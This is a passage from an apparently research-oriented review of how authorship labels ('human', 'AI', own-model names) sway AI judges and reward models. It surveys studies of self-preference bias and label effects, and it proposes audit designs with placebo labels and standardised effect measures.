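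To measure how common these reversals were, the researchers sorted the judges' arguments into six criteria. Two people coded 98 pairs of explanations to test the scheme, and three language models then coded all of them without being told which labels the judge had seen. A reversal counted only if at least two of the three models agreed on it. Arguments about vocabulary, formal rules or fit with the genre switched to the other text in about 30% of the pairs where both explanations used them. The figure was 25% for naturalness of voice, 13% for novelty and 9% for clarity. The human coders often disagreed about whether an explanation mentioned naturalness or novelty, so those two figures are less reliable.

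Arguments about formal rules reversed when the label changed as often as arguments about genre did, even though anyone can check a formal rule by counting syllables or letters. A checkable criterion doesn't prevent bias from the label if the judge doesn't check it or can't count reliably. Arguments about clarity reversed less often, perhaps because Queneau's stranger experiments are hard to read under any label.

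The judges chose first and explained their choices afterwards. At least one criterion reversed 96% of the time when the verdict changed, but only about 1% of the time when it didn't. So although these reversals look like the clearest kind of double standard, the label may have swayed the choice, and the judge may then have found reasons for it. An auditor could test this by asking for a score on each criterion, in a separate conversation, without asking for a choice.

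### Health answers and the inside of a judge

Sun and colleagues gave eight AI judges the same task as their 40 human participants, who trusted health answers slightly less when the answers were labeled as AI-written. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With fixed decoding settings, the judges rated answers to 150 health questions. Both human-written and AI-written answers appeared under human labels and under AI labels.

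All eight judges rated an answer as less trustworthy when the label attributed it to an AI, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But all eight also rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals', whatever the label.

The trust score averages ratings of 13 statements, which makes it harder to decide whether the gap is a double standard. Some statements are about whether the answer is believable, and a reader might reasonably consider the source when judging that. Others are about whether the answer is clear and easy to read, which has nothing to do with who wrote it. Separate results for the two kinds of statement would show how much of the gap is unjustified.

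Ratings under the placebo label were closer to the human-label ratings than to the AI-label ratings. This suggests the judges were mainly harsh toward AI, whereas the people judging fallacious comments were mainly lenient toward humans.

The eye-tracker showed that people looked at the answer itself more often when it had an AI label than when it had a human one. They may have been checking it more carefully, which fits the idea that a human label reassures readers.

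For AI judges, the nearest equivalent is attention, a set of weights inside a language model that determines how much it draws on each earlier piece of text at each step. Companies usually keep these weights private, so Sun and colleagues examined six models that anyone can download. They measured attention in the last layer at the moment the model gave its rating. Because a label is much shorter than an answer, they compared attention per token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit:

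log ratio = ln(attention per token of label ÷ attention per token of answer)

Suppose a label of 10 tokens gets 2% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens gets 20%. The label gets 0.2% per token and the answer gets 0.1%, so the log ratio of the two is ln 2, or 0.69, even though the answer gets ten times as much attention in total. In the experiment, the log ratio was above zero for every model, and it was higher with the human label than with the AI label.

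The other measure was uncertainty, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the five possible ratings:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

A judge that assigns 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to a 5 has an entropy of 0.33. If it splits the probability equally between the two, the entropy is 0.69. Entropy was generally higher under the AI label.

As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, both measures are correlational. They show what changed inside the models along with the ratings, but not what caused the ratings to change. The placebo label drew the most attention of the three, yet its ratings stayed close to those under the human label, so the amount of attention a label gets is a poor guide to its effect on the score. The higher entropy may also be a by-product of the lower ratings. A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 has little uncertainty, and anything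 that lowers its ratings may spread them out. A causal test would be to block the model's access to the label during the rating and check whether the gap closes.

### Labels that add a nationality or an identity

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that a plain AI label had almost no effect on ratings, while a label giving a nationality sometimes had a very large effect. Four models each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

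With no label, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to a language model lowered average agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The label "a person" moved each judge's ratings in the same direction as the AI label did, so part of these tiny effects came from naming any author. Scores were so close to the maximum that they could hide a label's positive effect, but they had plenty of room to fall if a label lowered agreement.

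The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points on average. On international politics, the drop was 24.43 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.22 for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.51 points could have been due to chance.

The judges' explanations suggest that they marked a statement down when its view didn't fit the author's supposed nationality. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the view didn't fit the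 American system.

In these cases, the judges seem to have rated how well the statement suited its author rather than how far they agreed with it. Applying a different criterion is a double standard, but it need not involve hostility toward Chinese or American people. This substitution may also explain why the AI label had so little effect here, since "a language model" suggests no particular position on Taiwan. An auditor who suspects it can add a sentence to the prompt asking for the judge's own view of the claim.

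Cheong, Guo and colleagues (*Penalizing Transparency?*, 2025) varied the author's race and gender and whether the author disclosed using AI. Their 1,970 human participants each read the same human-written health-news article. The author's photo, name and biography presented a man, a woman or a non-binary person who was Asian, Black or White. Half the versions stated that the author had used AI tools. All versions said when the statistics were last updated, so even those without an AI disclosure had a notice. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each rated the article 1,260 times.

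Disclosing AI help lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.112 points out of 7 and Qwen's by 0.133. The drop among human raters was also below 0.15 points but, unlike the models', didn't measurably depend on who the author was. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.133 points above men. These preferences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help, so disclosure lowered the favoured authors' ratings more than the others'.

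The researchers suggest that training to treat groups fairly had over-corrected, and that the correction was fragile. Some of this may have a simpler explanation. To make identity noticeable, the biographies mentioned related expertise, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities, which is a relevant qualification for writing about health. The study also used only one article and two small models that are now old. Its lasting contribution is its design, because an audit with only anonymous authors can't detect that disclosure hurts some authors more than others.

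### Ratings, yes-or-no answers and citations

A University of Verona study by Rospocher and colleagues suggests that the form of the question also matters. ChatGPT wrote three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. Four models then filled in a questionnaire about each story, with the prompt attributing the story to a human, an AI or both together. Each model did this 100 times for every combination of story and label, starting afresh each time, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

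| Question | "Human" | "Human and AI" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, 1 to 7 | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting, 1 to 7 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize, 1 to 5 | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Contains violence | 33.0% yes | 29.0% yes | 30.7% yes |
| Suitable for children | 87.2% yes | 88.6% yes | 86.2% yes |

The AI label lowered nearly every favourable rating but made little difference to the yes-or-no answers. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that whether a story contains violence is more objective than whether it is beautiful. They also point out that a rating scale leaves more room for small changes. If a judge gives "no" a very high probability when asked whether a story contains violence, a label can lower that probability slightly without changing the answer. Also asking the judge to rate violence on a seven-point scale would separate the two explanations.

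Some gaps in the questionnaire are not double standards. The prize question is about what other people would do, and a judge may correctly predict that a jury would be reluctant to reward an AI. Another question was about the story's inclusiveness "considering the stated authorship", so a judge that took the label into account was following instructions. The gaps for "beautiful" and "exciting" are better evidence of bias. But the margins of error reflect repeated runs on three stories, so they are too narrow for claims about stories in general.

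Some AI systems evaluate texts without scoring them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The model's choice of what to cite determines which authors get credit and perhaps readers. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether authorship labels affect that choice.

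They took 500 questions from each of two public collections and used those for which only one of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Llama 3 rewrote documents to produce AI versions with the same information. The document with the answer then came from one kind of author and all the others came from the other kind, with true labels, flipped labels or none. For one of the collections, GPT-4 cited the right document this often:

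| Real author of the right document | No labels | "Human" on it, "AI" on the rest | "AI" on it, "human" on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.8% | 72.2% | 65.0% |
| AI | 68.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% |

Labeling a document as human-written helped it by more than seven points, whoever had really written it. Two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, showed a similar preference. The share of correct answers hardly changed (by less than two points for GPT-4), so the labels mainly affected which documents got credit. A document's author was irrelevant to the task, which was to cite the document that contained the answer. The design can't show whether GPT-4 favored the human label or penalized the AI label, because every document's label changed at the same time.

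### Why the effects range so widely

| Judgment | Source | Judges | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better match to a style | *The human-authorship halo* | 13 | Flipped against true labels | 34.3 points, or about 23 with symmetrical labels |
| Trust in health answers | Sun and colleagues | 8 | AI against human label | Lower for all eight |
| Beauty of stories | Rospocher and colleagues | 4 | AI against human label | 0.42 of 7 lower |
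| Quality of a news article | Cheong and colleagues | 2 | AI help disclosed or not | 0.11 to 0.13 of 7 lower |
| Agreement with statements | Germani and Spitale | 4 | AI label against none | From 0.85 of 100 lower to 0.60 higher |
| Citing the right document | Abolghasemi and colleagues | 3 | Human against AI label on it | More often under the human label |

The best evidence that the task matters comes from two models that were tested in two different experiments. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both trusted health answers less under an AI label, but their ratings of fallacious and sound comments showed no significant difference between any two labels. Because the same models took part in both experiments, a difference between generations can't explain the contrast. Asking about trust prompts the judge to consider the source, while asking about logic doesn't. The wording may also have contributed,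 since the health labels credited the human answers to "Human Professionals".

**Response format.** The largest shifts come from forced choices, which magnify small biases when the texts are evenly matched. Saraf and colleagues' comparison of votes with scores also suggests this. The percentages in the table's first row therefore can't be compared directly with the score differences below them.

**Label prominence.** In the style experiments, opposing labels stood directly above the two texts and were the only other difference between the options. The news article's disclosure appeared alongside a photo, a biography and a line about statistics, which made it less prominent. The results fit the idea that more prominent labels have larger effects, but the tasks also differed. A proper test would keep the text and the question the same and move one label from the heading to a footnote.

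Newer models did not always resist labels better in the style experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest judges, was the most affected in the first experiment. But in the explanations from the second, GPT-4, from 2023, reversed its arguments about vocabulary in 13.5% of pairs, while Mistral Medium 3, from 2025, did so in 48.1%.

Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these judges, so the measured sizes of the label effects are not estimates for current systems. Popov's more recent judges still gave slightly lower marks to files with AI names, but a filename is a different kind of label from an explicit statement of authorship. Running the same texts, labels and prompts on each new model would show whether the effect is fading.

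Results are also mixed on whether AI judges are more biased than people. The models' judgments shifted more than people's in choices between literary styles, and less in judgments of fallacies. For the news article, Cheong and colleagues found that models and people applied penalties of similar size. Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge could therefore reduce or worsen a double standard, depending on the task and the model.

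## Separating the effect of a label from a judge's liking for its own work

An AI judge may favor AI writing and still give a text a lower score when it is labeled "AI-generated". It may favor AI writing because the writing is good, because the style is familiar, or because the judge's own model wrote it. Popov's second study found both effects. With a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by their own companies' models 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, but both gave lower scores when the filename named an AI.

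The two effects can cancel. Suppose a human text and an AI text both deserve 6.5, and the judge adds 0.3 points for AI style and takes off 0.3 for an AI label:

| Real author | No label | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| AI | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

With true labels, both texts score 6.5, so the auditor sees no bias. Without labels, the AI text scores 0.3 points higher, which shows the judge's liking for AI style but not its penalty for the label. That difference could disappear if the judge guesses from the style that an AI wrote the text and deducts points.

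### The original claims

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each choose between its own summary of a news article and one from another source. For any two of these models, the rates at which each chose its own summary over the other's added up to more than 100%. Two perfect judges would agree on the better summary, so their rates would add up to 100%.

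Poor judgment can also push the total above 100%. If GPT-4 chooses its own summaries 80% of the time because they are better, and Llama 2 guesses and so chooses its own 50% of the time, the total is 130%. Llama 2 may well have been close to guessing, since it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognized them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy. Extra training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and as a model got better at recognizing its own summaries, its preference for them grew.

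Swapping the labels that stated who had written each summary made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary labeled as their own, but only for one of two collections of news articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the cause of self-preference. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 chose the same answer 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose that one 42.5% of the time. The difference of 52 percentage points gave GPT-4 a self-preference score of 0.52, the largest among eight models.

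A fair judge can get a high score on this measure too. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better 90% of the time, and that people and the judge each pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently. The judge will then agree with 89% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, because half of the votes against it are mistakes. That gives an unbiased judge a self-preference score of 0.39.

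The evidence for familiarity came from perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability, as it usually does with its own writing. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judges had written them. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text, but they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score.

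Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers by perplexity and still found self-preference in the quarter most familiar to each judge. The effect was clear for programming tasks but tiny for health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for answers that the judge recognized as its own. But the most familiar quarter is broad enough that a judge's own answers may still be the most familiar ones in it.

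### Better answers and bad guesses

A model that writes the best answers should prefer its own. To allow for this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with three other AI models acting as neutral judges:

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − neutral judges' win rate for the same answers

Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. Neutral judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own work. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have wrongly suggested self-preference by Qwen.

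Style accounted for part of the remaining self-preference. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

An incompetent judge can still score high on this formula without being biased. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a self-preference of 41.7 points when its answers competed with those of a Llama model 140 times its size. If the neutral judges gave such a weak model 5% of the wins, a judge that chose at random would give it 50% and appear to have a self-preference of 45 points.

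In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a separate team (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. They looked at cases where either the judge's own answer or a rival's was correct, but not both. When the strongest judges chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, it was correct more than 95% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

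Standing by a mistake need not be self-preference either. A model that has got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured how much more readily the judge chose its own. For summaries, where no answer is simply wrong, they used ones that a stronger model had judged inferior. Three of their results show how widely the judges differed:

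| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer | Chose another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

In a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than its own, which is the opposite direction from their claim.

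Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' general difficulty with the questions. The remaining tenth or so is an average of varied results. In 44% of their experiments, the judges showed no self-preference or favored other models' work, while several large models clearly favored their own.

Another model's wrong answer may also be easier to spot, or may conflict with the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

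### A taste that AI models share

Comparing an AI judge with other AI judges can't reveal a preference they all have. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin could separate a model's liking for AI writing in general from its liking for its own writing.

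All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A model's preference for its own writing added only 1.9 percentage points on average (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected an extra effect of 5 points, but it used models from 2024 or earlier.

An auditor who wants to know whether an AI judge favours AI writing needs human ratings of quality, or answers that can be checked. Having the judge mark only other models' work isn't enough. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scored its own output, yet by Żatuchin's account the judges still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

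### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a story, in its assessment, and repeated this 30 times. The judges scored these selections, and no stories were written from them. Because all the selections came from the same sentences, a judge could not recognize its own phrasing.

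The selections still differed from model to model. A simple program that compared each selection with the others correctly identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge could therefore have favoured its own selections.

In the first experiment, each of the ten models judged all 300 unlabeled selections three times. They marked each selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much its elements depended on one another, and whether the story seemed worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 marked its own selections down by 0.67 points.

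After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.181 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same marks. Without them, the average fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

The analysis can show self-preference in a judge with no apparent preferences. Suppose most judges give a model's selections 4 and everyone else's 5, while the model itself gives everything 5.5. Because most judges score the model's selections a point lower, the model's equal scores count as favouritism.

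Leaving out two judges after seeing their marks is debatable, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let self-preference differ between judges. The average was again 0.181, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that AI judges in general favour their own selections, but it doesn't rule out a substantial average effect. The judges also varied so much that some may well favour their own selections while others do the opposite.

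The second experiment added labels to pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally without labels. Each judge had 40 pairs, so some of its 30 selections appeared in more than one. It marked each selection separately under both labels, with these average marks:

| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
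| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the mark by more than 0.4 points, whoever made the selection. Six judges gave higher marks to selections labeled as their own, and lower marks to those labeled as another model's, than they gave without a label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised marks under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its marks under both labels, which might be a reaction to having any extra line. A placebo label would have tested this.

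Some of the gap may be reasonable. The prompt described the selection as "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story, so telling a judge that it made the choice itself gives it some evidence that the selection meets its own standards. This is a weaker reason for higher originality marks, because a useful element need not be original, but the label still raised those marks by 0.53 points.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A judge that simply favored work labeled as its own would have raised the feasibility score too. It may instead have associated its own name with ideas that are bold but hard to carry out.

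These results complicate any audit that uses a plain "AI" label, because an AI judge might take the label to mean its own work or another model's. Adding the labels "your own" and "another language model" alongside "human" would show whether a judge marks down AI work in general or only work by other models.

### Labels that name a model

Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a model's reputation can look like self-preference or its opposite. When ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude voted for the best of three blog posts in Saraf and colleagues' experiment, Gemini chose its own posts this often:

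| Name on Gemini's posts | Gemini's votes for them |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| "Gemini" | 11.3% |
| "Claude" | 51.4% |

When the posts were unlabeled, Gemini chose its own more often than the one time in three expected by chance. When its posts carried its name, it almost never chose them. Saraf and colleagues describe this as self-deprecation, but the other two judges were even harsher: with true labels, ChatGPT gave Gemini's posts 1.3% of its votes and Claude gave them none. A low opinion of the Gemini name, shared by all three judges, explains this better than modesty.

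The same comparison casts doubt on Claude's apparent self-preference. The share of Claude's votes that went to its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60% when the posts carried its name. But the other judges also gave the posts labeled "Claude" at least 54% of their votes, so little of that 60% is specific to Claude as a judge. With only ten blog topics, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

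An auditor who has to use real names should have several judges score the work under every name. The effect of a judge's own name is how much more the judge favours that name than the other judges do.

### Reporting both effects

To separate the effect of a label from a judge's liking for its own work, an auditor should pair every real source with every stated source, match the texts on blind scores, and report the effect of the real source and the effect of the stated source separately.

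The choice of blind scores matters because matching on a judge's own scores can hide its self-preference. Suppose a judge overrates its own texts by 0.3 points, so it gives 6.8 to one that deserves 6.5. An auditor who matches on that judge's scores would pair this text with a rival's text that deserves 6.8. The two then tie, and the judge seems to have no self-preference. For the same reason, the nearly equal rows in Chae and colleagues' table of labeled marks don't show that the judges were impartial toward their own selections, and only the unlabeled experiment provides evidence about that.

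The judge's own blind scores are suitable for studying the label's effect, but measuring the judge's liking for its own work requires an outside standard. Correct answers are the best standard where they exist. Otherwise, the auditor can use ratings from people who don't know who wrote the texts.

The auditor would report that the judge at the start of this section favors AI texts by 0.3 points and that an AI label lowers its scores by 0.3 points. Reporting only the total of zero would mislead anyone deciding whether to show the judge the labels, because removing them would give AI texts a 0.3-point advantage.

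## Testing reward models

A scalar reward model returns only a number for each response, so an auditor can't ask it to explain the score or instruct it to ignore authorship. An auditor can do both with a prompted AI judge, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a generative reward model. But a scalar reward model is easier to measure because the same input gives the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The auditor can therefore skip repeated calls and spend the whole budget on more texts.

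Nobody appears to have published a test that swaps human and AI labels on the same text and compares a scalar reward model's scores. The procedure described here is therefore a proposal. The closest evidence comes from tests of other kinds of irrelevant text.

### How training turns choices into scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a component that outputs a number. The training data consists of prompts with two responses each, one of which a rater preferred. To connect scores with choices, most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes:

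probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the formula gives a 62% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss:

loss = −ln(probability the formula gave to the response the rater chose)

If the two scores differ by 0.5, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 0.97 if the rater chose the other one. Because the data records which response won but not why, the reward model can reduce its loss by using any feature that winning responses tend to share, even one that raters didn't care about.

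The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training does little to make scores comparable across prompts. This affects where the auditor should put the label.

### The audit

The auditor collects a few hundred prompts, each with several responses like those the reward model would compare in practice. The auditor then makes three copies of each response, identical except for an added first line that reads "Author: human", "Author: AI" or, as a placebo, "Batch: blue". The reward model scores all three copies and the unlabeled original.

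In some systems the label would come from outside the response, so the auditor may want to put it in the prompt, for example as "An AI wrote the following answer." But changing the prompt can shift all the scores for reasons unrelated to quality, because training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. This makes a lower score under the "AI" prompt hard to interpret. The auditor can still check whether the label changes the score gap between a good answer and a flawed one, since both answers follow the same prompt.

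Raw score gaps also mean different things for different reward models, because some spread their scores much more widely than others. The auditor should therefore divide by the typical spread among responses to the same prompt:

standardised label effect = average of (score under "AI" − score under "human") ÷ standard deviation of scores within a prompt

If the AI label lowers scores by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect is −0.25. The same drop would be an effect of −1 for a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Calculating the standard deviation across all prompts would mix in differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't affect the choice among responses to any one prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *One Bias After Another* that a correction for length bias that works on pooled scores may not work when choosing among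 responses to a single prompt.

When repeated calls return the same score, the number of prompts needed depends only on how much the label effect varies between prompts. If the standardised effect has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 170 prompts give a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers often use best-of-N selection, which means generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose a company does this with two human answers and two AI answers to a customer's question. Suppose also that, compared with the placebo, the human label raises an answer's score by 0.1 points and the AI label lowers it by 0.4.

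| Answer | Placebo | True labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by an AI | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| B, by a person | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| C, by an AI | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| D, by a person | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

The placebo scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the standardised label effect is −0.25. Replacing the placebo with true labels changes the winner from answer A to answer B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers A to B falls from 57% to 45%.

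The auditor repeats the selection for every prompt and counts how often the winner changes. If scores follow a bell curve and the human and AI answers are equally good on average, a standardised effect of −0.25 changes the winner for about one prompt in twelve when there are four answers. With 64 answers, half human and half AI, it changes the winner for about one prompt in seven, because the best human answer and the best AI answer are usually closer in score.

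If all the answers carry the same label and the label shifts their scores equally, the highest-scoring answer stays the same. A label effect therefore matters most where labeled and unlabeled answers are compared, or where a model in training controls whether its answers disclose that it is an AI.

### When the label is merely strange

Few answers in a chatbot's preference data begin with "Author: human", and a reward model's scores can be unpredictable for text unlike its training data. A lower score may therefore reflect the unusual first line rather than the attribution.

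In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered a standard set of test questions for reward models in 28 ways, such as adding an invented Twitter handle or repeating "and true is true" five times. They made the same kind of change to the better and the worse response, so the ranking should have stayed the same. Instead, the ten reward models they tested, three of them generative, often became worse at picking the better response. In some cases the ranking held but the scores changed drastically. An auditor who compared a labeled response only with an unlabeled one could mistake such a change for a label effect.

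The placebo accounts for the extra line, but it doesn't help if one real label is stranger than the other. "Author: human" could well be the odder one, since AI wrote nearly all the responses in many preference datasets. The auditor should therefore also try several wordings of each label, as in these invented results:

| Wordings | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| "Author: human" / "Author: AI" | −0.4 | −0.9 |
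| "Written by a person" / "Written by AI" | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| "No AI was used" / "No person was involved" | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The numbers are changes from the unlabeled score, and the placebo's change is −0.5. The first two rows look like a penalty for AI authorship. The third row has the opposite result, which suggests that the reward model responds to the word "AI" whatever the sentence means. This worry is realistic, since *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that four reward models tended to score answers higher without the word "AI", which in that test was part of the answer and not a statement about its author.

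The auditor can also use each label's perplexity to measure how unusual its wording is. If the labels with the highest perplexity lose the most points, whether they name a human or an AI, then unusual wording explains the lost points better than a double standard does.

### The closest evidence

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to a label swap in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on public preference data, then put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical answers. One reward model, built from Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, favoured the answer with "I am a woman." over the same answer without a statement 98.8% of the time, and over the same answer with "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

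These percentages don't show how large the effect was, because even a 0.001 difference in score decides the winner between otherwise identical texts. A second test showed that the effect was large enough to matter, since putting "I am a woman." in front of the worse of two different answers reduced the reward model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

The study also shows why an unlabeled response is a poor baseline. Reward models trained on Reddit comments, which people wrote, generally ranked an answer lowest when it had no statement. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where AI wrote the answers, usually ranked the answer with no statement highest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a statement of human identity looks unnatural before a machine-written answer. By the same logic, "Author: human" could appear to raise or lower the score depending on the training data, even if the reward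 model treated human and AI labels alike.

Kumar and colleagues used older models, and their reward models read both answers in one input, whereas most reward models score each answer separately. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them more recent, including one that led a standard benchmark. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A hedge is more relevant to an answer's quality than the author's identity is, but like an author label, it adds only a few words and leaves the answer itself unchanged.

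The same five reward models also responded to style. Their scores correlated with how typical a text was of a particular language model. The correlation was usually only about 0.1 but sometimes reached 0.4. A reward model can therefore favour one AI's writing over another's even when the texts have no authorship labels.

### How raters' bias could reach a reward model

Both *The human-authorship halo* and Sun and colleagues suggest that AI models pick up people's label effects through training on human preferences, but neither tested this. It would take several steps, and researchers have shown only some of them.

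| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Raters favour text with a human label | Shown in many experiments, though not all |
| That bias enters preference data together with the labels | Conjecture |
| Reward models learn skews in preference data | Shown for other features |
| Reward models learn to favour human labels this way | Conjecture |
| Training with a skewed reward model changes what a language model writes | Shown for other features |

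It isn't clear that the bias often gets into the data. Raters typically compare two AI responses with no authorship labels. Even if they see labels, the developer may save only the texts and the choices, in which case the reward model can't learn to respond to the label. It might still learn to mark down prose that sounds like AI if the labels were true, but if they were random, the raters' bias would only add noise.

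Some labels, such as "As an AI language model", reach the reward model because they are part of the response. But that phrase often introduces a refusal, which raters may reject because it is unhelpful. The reward model could then learn to penalize mentions of AI authorship even though no rater objected to them.

Good evidence shows that reward models learn other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that raters' preferred responses tend to be longer, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of two responses was formatted as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

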